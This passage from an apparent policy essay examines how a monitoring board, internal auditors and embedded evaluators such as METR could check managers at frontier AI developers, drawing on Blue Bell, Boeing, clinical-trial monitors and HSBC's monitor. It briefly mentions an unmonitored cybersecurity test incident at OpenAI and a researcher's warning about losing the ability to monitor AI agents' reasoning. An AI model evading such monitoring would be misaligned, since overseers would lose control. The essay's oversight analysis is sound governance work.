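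OpenAI has moved in this direction since the incident. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. These are safety measures, but they also make conduct much easier to check. With a 30-minute rule, a monitor can start by comparing the timestamps of the alert and the response, where before it would have had to argue about whether the on-call staff judged the situation well.

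The same approach helps when a manager's intent is in question. A duty to be candid is hard to enforce, since a manager can nearly always claim that he forgot or that the directors misunderstood him. A duty to tell the directors about each planned launch and serious security incident within a fixed number of days is easier to enforce, because the monitoring board can compare the date the manager learned of the matter with the date the directors did. It can report that he was nine days late without accusing him of lying. If he is repeatedly late, and only with bad news, the directors can judge for themselves whether the delays are deliberate.

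If two executives privately agree to keep a problem from the directors, write nothing down and later tell the same story, a monitoring board probably won't discover it unless a third person knew of the problem and decides to talk.

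## Who does the checking: internal auditors and embedded evaluators

Most members of a monitoring board will work part-time and have other jobs. They can read a list of unmonitored tests, but they cannot inspect a training run or go through a month of security alerts, so they need others to do that work for them. The two main candidates are internal auditors, who work for the company, and embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but have long-term access to the company's systems and staff, much as employees do.

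### Internal audit and the three lines

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, was among the first to argue that AI companies should have internal auditors. He uses the term narrowly, to mean a separate team that tests whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through the audit committee. People may also call it an internal audit when engineers test their own company's model, but those engineers answer to the managers whose product they are testing.

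The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, is the usual description of where an internal audit team belongs in a company. The first line provides the company's products and is ultimately responsible for managing their risks. At an AI developer, it would include the researchers who train and release models. The second line is made up of specialists, such as a security team, who help and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line. It takes no part in running the business, and it tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

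In the weeks before the Hugging Face incident, the people running OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations were roughly the first line, and the staff who handled the June alert were closer to the second. An internal auditor could have asked months earlier, without having to judge the alert itself, whether there was a rule for when such an alert must stop a test and whether anyone checked that the monitoring software covered every test.

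Schuett cites studies of other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is modest, since well-run companies may both invest in auditors and have less fraud for other reasons. He also notes that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the results depend on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice. This last limit is a serious problem at an AI developer, where auditors have few established practices for comparison.

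### From plan to report

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turned the proposal into practical choices. They divide audit work into five stages, in which the auditors learn how the organisation works, identify and assess its risks, list everything they could audit, draw up a plan, and then carry out the audits and report. The head of internal audit proposes the plan and the board approves it, so managers do not decide which parts of the company go unaudited.

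If a developer's rule is that nobody may restart a stopped test without a signed note, the auditor first asks whether the rule would work if everybody obeyed it. It would not if the engineer who wants the restart could sign the note himself. She then takes the list of restarts directly from the computer system rather than from the team, and looks for a note that predates each one. If 36 of 40 restarts have a note, she asks about the other four. One may be an error in the log, while the other three may all involve the same manager. She reports to the board the missing notes, the manager's response, and the date by which he has agreed to fix the problem. After that date she checks again.

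This audit needs very little knowledge of machine learning. Gomez and colleagues call it a governance-level audit, which examines who may decide, who may override a decision, and how warnings travel upwards. System-level audits cover measures such as access controls and monitoring, and model-level audits test whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about a model, but they are expensive, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Governance-level audits are cheaper and their results last longer.

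This is convenient for a monitoring board, because most questions about managers' conduct are governance-level questions. But a manager can pass a governance-level audit by following every step of a release procedure, even if the safety test could never have found the danger, so somebody also has to examine the test itself.

Gomez and colleagues then go through the company's options:

- **Staffing.** The company can employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm for everything, or have an internal head of audit direct outside specialists. They favour the mixed arrangement, because the company can give its own staff the most sensitive material and still bring in outsiders for credibility.
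- **Frequency.** Audits can be annual, quarterly, continuous, or prompted by events. The paper recommends different frequencies for different subjects.
- **Access.** Auditors may see policies and organisation charts, internal reports and designs for controls, interviews and incident records, or technical material such as logs and code. For the most sensitive material, the company can use a "clean room", a controlled environment for examining it, or let access expire after a set time.

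A company that gave its auditors only policies and organisation charts would be showing them how managers are supposed to behave.

The timing of audits matters more at an AI developer than at a bank or a food company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three are released between annual audits. Illinois bill SB 315 includes an annual audit requirement. A yearly audit is reasonable for rules about who may approve a release, since these change slowly, and a legal duty makes it harder for managers to postpone the audit in a busy year. But it is a poor way to check a model's safety tests, because the company may already have replaced the model. A monitoring board could treat the annual audit as a minimum and ask for quick reviews after an incident or before a major release.

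### What developers have promised on paper

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 per cent on oversight by a board risk committee. The table gives the scores of seven companies on three criteria.

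| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |

These scores measure what a company has promised in one document. Zero means that the framework does not mention the subject, so a company with a large audit department could still score zero. A high score does not show that the company keeps its promise or that the auditor it hires is any good. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than loose wording ("we may consider"), which is sensible because it is hard to show that a manager has broken a promise to consider something. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42,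 an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. They disclose this connection, which is relevant because G42 is at the top of the column on external audit.

For a monitoring board's purposes, the scoring is a little too harsh on audits that check only whether a company follows its own procedures. G42 lost marks because its internal audits would verify compliance with its policy, not whether the policy's controls are effective. Anthropic's outside reviews similarly covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That is a real gap if the aim is to make models safe, but procedural compliance is most of what a board needs to check to find out whether managers do what they said they would.

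Some of the scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero on internal audit, but they have since signed the White House accord, which includes promises of an internal checking team and an outside auditor. A new round of scoring would have to check whether the companies' frameworks now include those promises.

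All twelve companies also scored zero on whether they had promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The following year, publication rights became a central issue in the negotiations over embedded evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that such evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, talk directly to employees, and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. This last task comes close to the work of a monitoring board. Anthropic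 acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, nor a settled way to fund them.

Anthropic gave the first detailed terms on 15 October, when it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

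Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

- The first tier carries out narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report.
- The second tier receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public.
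- The third tier, which so far contains only METR, has employee-like access and similar publication rights.

This is much more access than METR had before. For a 2025 pilot review, METR worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received five passages left out of the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). In both cases Anthropic decided what to send. A METR employee with a company laptop can find documents that nobody thought to send or that someone at the company would have preferred to withhold.

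Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. Privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice, is the worrying exclusion for anyone who wants to check managers, because a company that suspects an executive of misconduct will usually call its lawyers first. Managers may also be tempted to copy a lawyer into an awkward discussion and then treat the whole thread as privileged, whether or not a court would agree. A monitoring board could ask for a list of the safety documents withheld as privileged, with the date and the people involved, and have an independent lawyer examine a sample.

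METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of their models), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. By contrast, Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. The investment does not by itself break that rule, but a monitoring board would want to see the contract before relying on Accenture's findings.

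OpenAI was further behind. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

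### What METR found, and what readers could check

In November METR published another investigation at Anthropic, this one into how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

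METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. The agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had removed commercially sensitive details that could show others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also said the project was separate from the commitment to embed evaluators. The terms announced in October allow only narrowly defined redactions, so later reports may be fuller.

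McCandlish's reason may well be good. But he is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy. Outsiders have only the company's word that the missing passages contain trade secrets and nothing embarrassing.

The same work produced a finding that bears much more directly on managers' conduct. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models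 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The public version sounded more certain than the private one, and METR could find the difference because it had both documents. This does not show that anybody lied. The private report also said that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" was a fair summary of the company's best guess.

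### The October dismissals

An evaluator with access to every system still needs employees willing to explain what she is looking at. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as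 an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not say publicly what the further breach was.

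Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private, and an employee who works with evaluators can still mishandle information. Either way, the remaining employees have to guess which conversations are safe. The three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, asking the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the request and a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

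Clear rules would help, and embedding makes them easier to write. If METR's staff are already entitled to read a document, an employee who discusses it with them has not leaked anything. The company could list the few subjects that are off limits and promise not to discipline anyone for talking to an evaluator about anything else. A monitoring board that reviewed dismissals of safety staff could check whether the company kept this promise. In October, such a board could have told the public whether the files supported OpenAI's reason without revealing their contents.

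### Whom to ask, and who should get the answer

Internal auditors know the company better than embedded evaluators do. They learn which teams keep poor records and which managers routinely make excuses, and they stay long enough to see whether anything changes. An evaluator such as METR knows more about how models fail and how safety tests can mislead, and it has worked with several developers, so it can notice when one does something unusual. But METR's reviews have mostly been separate projects, and six people cannot follow everything at a company the size of Anthropic, even if they are based there permanently.

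Neither the internal auditor nor the embedded evaluator is fully independent. The auditor's salary and career depend on the company, and her reporting line protects her only if the directors will back her against a chief executive they like. METR can do without the company's money but needs its permission to be there. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. That comparison overstates the evaluator's independence, because a bank cannot choose or refuse its inspector.

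A monitoring board should use both internal auditors and embedded evaluators, because they answer different questions and each answer is much less useful without the other. When a company releases a model, internal auditors can establish whether the required safety test took place before the release decision and whether the decision maker saw the result. Embedded evaluators can say whether the test could have found the danger.

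The head of internal audit should send every report, identically worded, to the monitoring board and the directors' audit committee at the same time. The directors have the power to fix problems, and they would lose their own auditor if reports went only to the monitoring board. But if the monitoring board had to get reports through the audit committee, it would depend on directors who may have voted for the decision under review. The monitoring board should also be able to add subjects to the audit plan, and the company should need its consent to dismiss the head of audit. This consent is an approval right, but it gives the monitoring board no say in what the company trains or releases.

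Embedded evaluators should keep the right to publish, because managers cannot quietly ignore a published report. They should also give the monitoring board their full draft when they send it to the company for redaction. The board could then compare the draft with the published version and state publicly whether the cuts protected secrets or prevented embarrassment. It would sometimes need a specialist's help, since METR notes that some of Anthropic's redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they conceal.

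Internal audit can check how the company treats the evaluators by comparing when they asked for documents or interviews with when they got them. Wirecard kept KPMG waiting for months. If an AI developer did the same to METR, the monitoring board should hear about it while the evaluators are still waiting.

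## How a finding takes effect when the board cannot give orders

Suppose the head of internal audit sends a monitoring board proof that an executive restarted a dangerous test without approval and then told the directors he had approval. The board cannot dismiss him, cut his pay or stop the test, so what happens to him depends on what other people do with the finding.

### When a manager is deterred

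A simple condition from the economics of crime shows how much this matters. Misconduct gains the manager g. The monitor detects it with probability p, somebody with power acts on the finding with probability q, and the manager then loses L. If he weighs only gains and losses, he is deterred only if

p × q × L > g

Suppose a manager gains 10 from the misconduct and loses 100 if he is punished. The table shows how often the monitor must catch him at different values of q.

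| Chance that somebody acts on a finding (q) | Detection rate that deters him (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None, since even certain detection costs him only 5 on average |
| 0.2 | Above 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Above 0.2 |
| 1 | Above 0.1 |

At q = 0.05, even a board with perfect access to records and excellent auditors would not deter this manager. At q = 0.5, a board would deter the manager by catching slightly more than one case in five. A board that already detects 60 per cent of misconduct cannot double p, but it may be able to double q several times.

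Raising q, the chance that a finding leads to punishment, can lower p, the chance of detection, because managers who expect punishment hide more. With a penalty of 100, if q rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while p falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the manager's expected loss still grows from 12 to 15. If p falls to 0.15, the expected loss is only 7.5, which is too little to deter the manager from cheating. A very low q also reduces detection, because employees will stop bringing evidence to a board whose findings rarely have consequences.

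Several weak ways to prompt action can add up. If a board has five independent channels, each with a 10 per cent chance of producing action, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Real channels are less independent. If the directors, investors and staff all admire the chief executive, for example, most of the channels may fail together.

### Telling the people who can remove managers

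The most direct channel is a report to the directors, who can dismiss an executive, or to whoever elects the directors if the directors are part of the problem. The report has to get past the managers first. At Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, managers did not pass the warnings on to the directors.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), an opinion of Delaware's Supreme Court, sets out a shareholder's allegations about Blue Bell. Federal and state inspectors repeatedly found hygiene failures at the company's plants from 2009 onwards, and in May 2010 federal inspectors reported ten violations to the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The directors' minutes for 2014 mention none of this, although they record that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The directors met again on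 19 February 2015 without discussing listeria. Four days later, the company began its first recall in an outbreak that killed three people.

Blue Bell had inspectors, laboratories and an outside auditor, so p was high. But the managers did not pass the bad results on to the directors, who heard the good news and were the only people who could have dismissed the managers. A monitoring board should therefore have the right to send a finding directly to every director on the same day it tells the managers.

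Directors can act on a finding that falls short of proving fraud. In a 2026 Delaware case, *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a chief executive argued that directors had acted against him in bad faith to benefit his sisters, with whom he was in dispute. He proved that he was a good operator and that problems with the business were not why the directors removed him. He still lost, because the court found that the directors had rationally judged his longstanding resistance to oversight a threat to the company. A monitor that documents obstruction, such as months of delay in handing over records, may give directors enough to act on even when it cannot establish what the manager was hiding.

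Reporting a finding to the directors has little effect if they owe their seats to the manager in question. Where a founder holds most of the votes, he also controls how shareholders respond to a report, so reporting may work well against his subordinates but hardly at all against him. Directors must also be able to prevent a dismissed manager from returning, which OpenAI's could not do in 2023, and they will consider this before they vote.

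### Warnings that expose directors to liability

A written warning can also give directors a personal reason to act. Under the doctrine from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They breach this duty if they have no reporting and control system at all, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it. A dated letter about a manager's misconduct is evidence that the directors knew of it.

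Blue Bell's directors argued that the company was subject to food safety rules, that it gave staff safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that government inspectors visited regularly. A lower court dismissed the claim against them. The Supreme Court revived it because these facts showed only that managers were nominally meeting standard requirements, not that the directors had tried to keep themselves informed. The directors had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report on it. As Strine stresses, Blue Bell essentially made one product, so its safety was central to the business. A company that sells little besides AI models is in much the same position.

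In September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a similar claim against Boeing directors, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the decision in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a "corporate trauma" involving product safety.

The case also shows why a warning should be in writing. Shareholders can demand certain company records before they sue, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their oversight in records they can produce in response. Blue Bell's shareholder built his complaint largely on minutes that hardly mentioned food safety. Since 2025, Delaware has limited these demands mostly to formal records, such as minutes and board papers. A monitoring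 board should therefore address its warning to the directors and ask them to record it in their minutes, since a shareholder may never see a private email to the chair.

The risk to directors is smaller than it sounds, because courts have called the *Caremark* claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. In *Stone v. Ritter*, a bank paid $50 million in fines because its employees had failed to comply with a law against money laundering, but the claim against its directors was dismissed because they had put real resources into compliance. A claim against General Motors' directors also failed, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. Blue Bell's shareholder won only the right to continue his case, at a stage when the court had to draw every fair inference in his favour. When directors do settle, insurers commonly pay.

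A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must also show that too few directors could decide impartially whether the company should sue. The lower court found Blue Bell's shareholder one director short. He won on appeal because the court doubted that one more director could be impartial. That director had risen from administrative assistant to finance chief under the Kruse family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Without those ties, the claim against the managers might have failed.

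According to Strine, shareholders usually lose these cases when directors can point to a relevant committee, regular reports, or outside monitors. A company's lawyers might therefore recommend a monitoring board mainly to protect the directors. That is a good reason to set one up, as long as its reports contain real warnings, because directors accused of ignoring a specific warning on file can't defend themselves just by showing that a monitoring system existed.

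### Liability at a public benefit corporation

Liability is a weaker threat in some respects at public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm. Delaware's statute protects directors' decisions about how to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects, if those decisions are informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve them. A director who reads a monitor's warning, discusses it and votes for the release anyway has made an informed decision, so the warning may even help her defence.

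Under the statute, directors also owe the public no duty based on its interest in the company's public purpose. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $1 trillion, 2 per cent is $20 billion. Investors with that much at stake are unlikely to sue over the premature release of a profitable model.

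The threshold applies to suits about balancing, so a small shareholder could presumably still bring a *Caremark* claim if a failure of oversight had damaged the company. Directors may weigh lawful risks but may not knowingly let the company break the law. A monitor's warning is therefore much more powerful if it identifies a breach of law, which under California's SB 53 can include a large developer's breach of its own safety framework.

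### Notice to a regulator

A regulator or attorney general can investigate, demand documents and go to court, and does not depend on the chief executive for a job. But these officials need legal authority over the conduct, and a manager who misleads his directors about a product launch may not have broken any law they enforce.

Penalties can also be too small. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Because the company pays the penalty, the manager's own L may be close to zero unless the directors punish him afterwards. An attorney general has more influence with a continuing role in a company's affairs, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware have at OpenAI.

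Officials may do little with the reports they receive. Inspectors had been reporting problems at Blue Bell's plants for more than five years before the recall. If a monitoring board sends a regulator everything, the regulator will probably neglect its reports too, and managers will treat every conversation with the board as if it were testimony.

A fixed trigger would help with both problems. The board's founding contract could require it to notify a named official if the directors have not answered a serious finding within 30 days, and could waive confidentiality for that purpose. The managers would have time to put things right, and they could not accuse the board of going to the authorities out of spite. Mandatory reporting gives Italy's statutory auditors a similar advantage.

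### Publication and resignation

Publishing a finding shows it to people the managers depend on, including staff, customers, investors and lawmakers. None of them has to act on it, as Britain's prison monitors have found.

Publishing findings would be more effective if the company committed to publishing a reply to each one within two months, saying what it would do or why it disagreed. A manager could then no longer avoid a finding by waiting. Readers could compare the two accounts, and a year later the board could check whether the manager had done what was promised in the reply.

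Publishing an accusation punishes a manager before anyone has tested the claim, and a mistaken accusation could ruin an honest person's career. The board should show the manager the draft and include the manager's reply. It also has to publish only serious findings, because employees will be less frank if every interview may end up in the newspapers. If the company can veto what the board publishes, managers have little reason to fear publication.

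Members who cannot publish can still resign together, as members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022. One member's resignation is easy to attribute to a new job or a quarrel. If all the members resign at once and say they can no longer vouch for what managers tell them, they warn outsiders without disclosing any confidential documents.

Threatening to resign is more useful to the board than resigning. Members who resign lose their access, and the managers may be able to replace them with more compliant people. Resignation also hurts a company only if it needs the board, for instance because a large investor or customer insisted on one. Managers who find the board a nuisance may otherwise welcome its resignation. The board's rules could make resignation more damaging to the managers by letting departing members publish their reasons and choose their own successors.

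### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Independent data monitoring committees are well established in medicine, and they mostly give advice. In many clinical trials, patients and their doctors do not know who is receiving the new drug and who is receiving a placebo. The monitoring committee may look at the unblinded results while the trial is running, and it usually recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) or a steering committee makes the decision.

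The RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments shows how precise this advice can be. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that on 11 May 2022 the committee, citing safety concerns, recommended that the trial stop giving higher doses of corticosteroids to new patients who needed no oxygen or only simple oxygen. The committee encouraged the investigators to keep recruiting patients on ventilators, which they did until funding ended in March 2024.

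Sponsors are generally expected to follow such advice, but it is hard to find out how often they do. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles*, which covers trials in children, notes that earlier studies found trials report too little about what their committees do. If a sponsor ignored a recommendation and published nothing about it, a researcher who read only published papers would miss the case.

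There are still good reasons to expect compliance. The monitoring committee may be the only group that has seen the results. In the trial described by *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the steering committee learns whether the monitors recommend continuing, but not the interim results. A steering committee that overruled the monitors would be doing so without seeing the results, and would have to explain itself if patients then died.

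Those who refuse a board's advice may also have to report the refusal to another body. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol of a bowel cancer trial, leaves the final decision to the steering committee. But the committee must send the monitors' reports to the ethics committee and disclose any part of their advice that it does not follow. The protocol also sets some stopping rules in advance, so a sponsor who wanted to continue would have to dispute limits it had accepted before the trial began. The trial ends after the first interim analysis if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20 per cent higher than in the control group.

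Drug companies have a further reason to be careful, because they need a regulator's approval to sell the drug. If a company overrode a safety warning, the regulator would have strong reason to distrust its trial.

Not all trials have these protections. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined the documents of 42 trials. The documents showed that the sponsor could look at the data during the study in 8 trials and could not in 14, but were unclear for the other 20. In 23 trials, the sponsor could stop the study for any reason.

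A trial of Anatibant, a drug for brain injuries, shows how a sponsor can resist its monitors. Shakur, Andrews and colleagues (2009), in *The BRAIN TRIAL*, report that in November 2007 the monitoring committee had reviewed unblinded data on 140 patients and was worried about their safety. It disclosed limited results to the steering committee, which suspended recruitment until the monitors could review all 228 patients. That review did not happen for seven months because the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which ran the trial, was in a legal dispute with the sponsor, Xytis.

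For part of that time, an injunction from the High Court in London barred both committees from deciding or recommending that the trial end. Xytis also obtained the code that revealed which patients had received the drug, and ran three analyses of its own. In March 2008 the court dismissed all claims against the School and lifted the injunctions. The monitors finally saw the data in June and recommended that recruitment resume, but the funding was withdrawn and the trial ended with no reliable evidence that the drug had helped or harmed anyone.

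The paper gives one side's account, since several of the people who wrote it worked at the School. Recruitment did stop, and the monitors later advised restarting it, so this is not a case of a sponsor defying advice to stop. But the sponsor did get access to results that only the monitors had held, and a court order silenced the monitors for a time. A monitoring board at an AI developer could face the same treatment over trade secrets, so it would need its own lawyers and the money to pay them.

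### HSBC's monitor and the prosecutors

HSBC's monitor had much more leverage. In 2012 the bank entered a $1.9 billion deferred prosecution agreement with US prosecutors over its poor controls against money laundering, according to American Banker's *HSBC monitor report will remain sealed, appeals court rules*. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but do not pursue them as long as the company keeps its promises for a set period, which was five years for HSBC. The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, head of the compliance firm Exiger, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report*. He could not run the bank, but if he found that it was breaking its promises, prosecutors could take the charges to court.

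L was enormous for a large bank, since a criminal conviction could have cost it far more than the original settlement. Outsiders know much less about q, because prosecutors could choose whether to act and the public could not read the findings.

A thousand-page report on HSBC from January 2015 has been in dispute for more than a decade. John Gleeson, the judge overseeing the case, had it filed under seal. Hubert Dean Moore, a mortgage customer from Pennsylvania, asked the court to release it because he wanted to know whether HSBC still had problems. In January 2016 Gleeson ordered the publication of a redacted version, observing that he was not "a potted plant" (University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*).

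HSBC and the government both appealed, and in July 2017 they won. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Holds That US Deferred Prosecution Agreements Are Not Subject* (2017) explains that the appeals court did not consider the report a judicial document, so the public had no right to see it on that basis. The court also held that Gleeson had intruded on the prosecutors' role by supervising how they carried out the agreement, according to Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017). The monitor's findings therefore took effect only through the prosecutors, and no judge routinely checked how the prosecutors acted on them.

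BuzzFeed and its reporter Jason Leopold tried another route, the Freedom of Information Act. A court in Washington sided with the Justice Department in 2022, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in March 2024, in an opinion by Rogers (2024), and sent the case back. In March 2025 the lower court refused to rule for either side, but it later ruled for the department again (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Leopold v. DOJ*). BuzzFeed and Leopold appealed again. Three business groups, including the American Bankers Association, support continued secrecy (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit*).

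The government's case deserves some weight. The Department of Justice argued that release would make financial crime harder to prosecute, hinder bank regulation and threaten the security of institutions, according to its summary of the 2025 ruling, *Leopold v. DOJ* (2025). A detailed account of a bank's weak controls would certainly interest money launderers, much as an account of an AI developer's security failures would interest hackers. In 2022 the lower court had also accepted that disclosure might undermine public confidence in the bank and the monitor's effectiveness, according to the department's summary, *Leopold v. DOJ* (2022). The worry about confidence is much less persuasive, because the public ought to have less confidence in a company's managers if a monitor finds that they are misbehaving.

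Secrecy was tolerable in HSBC's case partly because prosecutors could read the whole report and use it to threaten the bank. HSBC had also disclosed some of the serious problems the monitor found. If a private monitor at an AI developer agreed to the same secrecy, it would have no one with comparable power to act on its findings.

### What an AI developer's board lacks

The table compares what gives force to the findings of each kind of monitor. The last column applies to a US developer that has set up its board by contract.

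| Support | Trial monitoring committee | HSBC's monitor | AI developer's monitoring board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody with power learns of a refusal | The ethics committee, where the protocol requires it | Prosecutors | Nobody, unless the contract provides for it |
| The company needs an outsider's permission | A regulator must approve the drug | Prosecutors decide whether to pursue the charges | US developers need no licence to release a model |
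| The monitor knows more than the people it advises | Often, if the results stay blinded | Probably, about the bank's failings | More than the directors, perhaps, but less than the managers about their own conduct |
| Everyone has agreed beforehand what counts as failure | In some trials, down to a percentage | The agreement sets the bank's obligations | Only as far as the safety framework is specific |

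A company can supply the first and last of these itself. It could agree that any refusal to act on a serious finding is automatically reported to every director, the largest investors and a named public official. It could also agree in advance on the consequences of certain findings. For example, an executive who knowingly gives the directors a false safety result might lose that year's bonus unless the independent directors vote to let him keep it and publish their reasons. The monitoring board would still make no business decisions, but ignoring its findings would no longer be the easiest course for everyone else.

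The missing outside permission is much harder to replace. A drug company that ignores its monitors risks being refused approval to sell its drug, and HSBC risked a criminal trial. An AI developer that ignores its monitoring board can still release the model immediately. Investors or large customers could provide a partial substitute by making their money conditional on the board's continued confidence in the managers, though they may want the release as much as the managers do. Otherwise, lawmakers would have to require outside permission for a release.

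## How monitors are captured and what slows it

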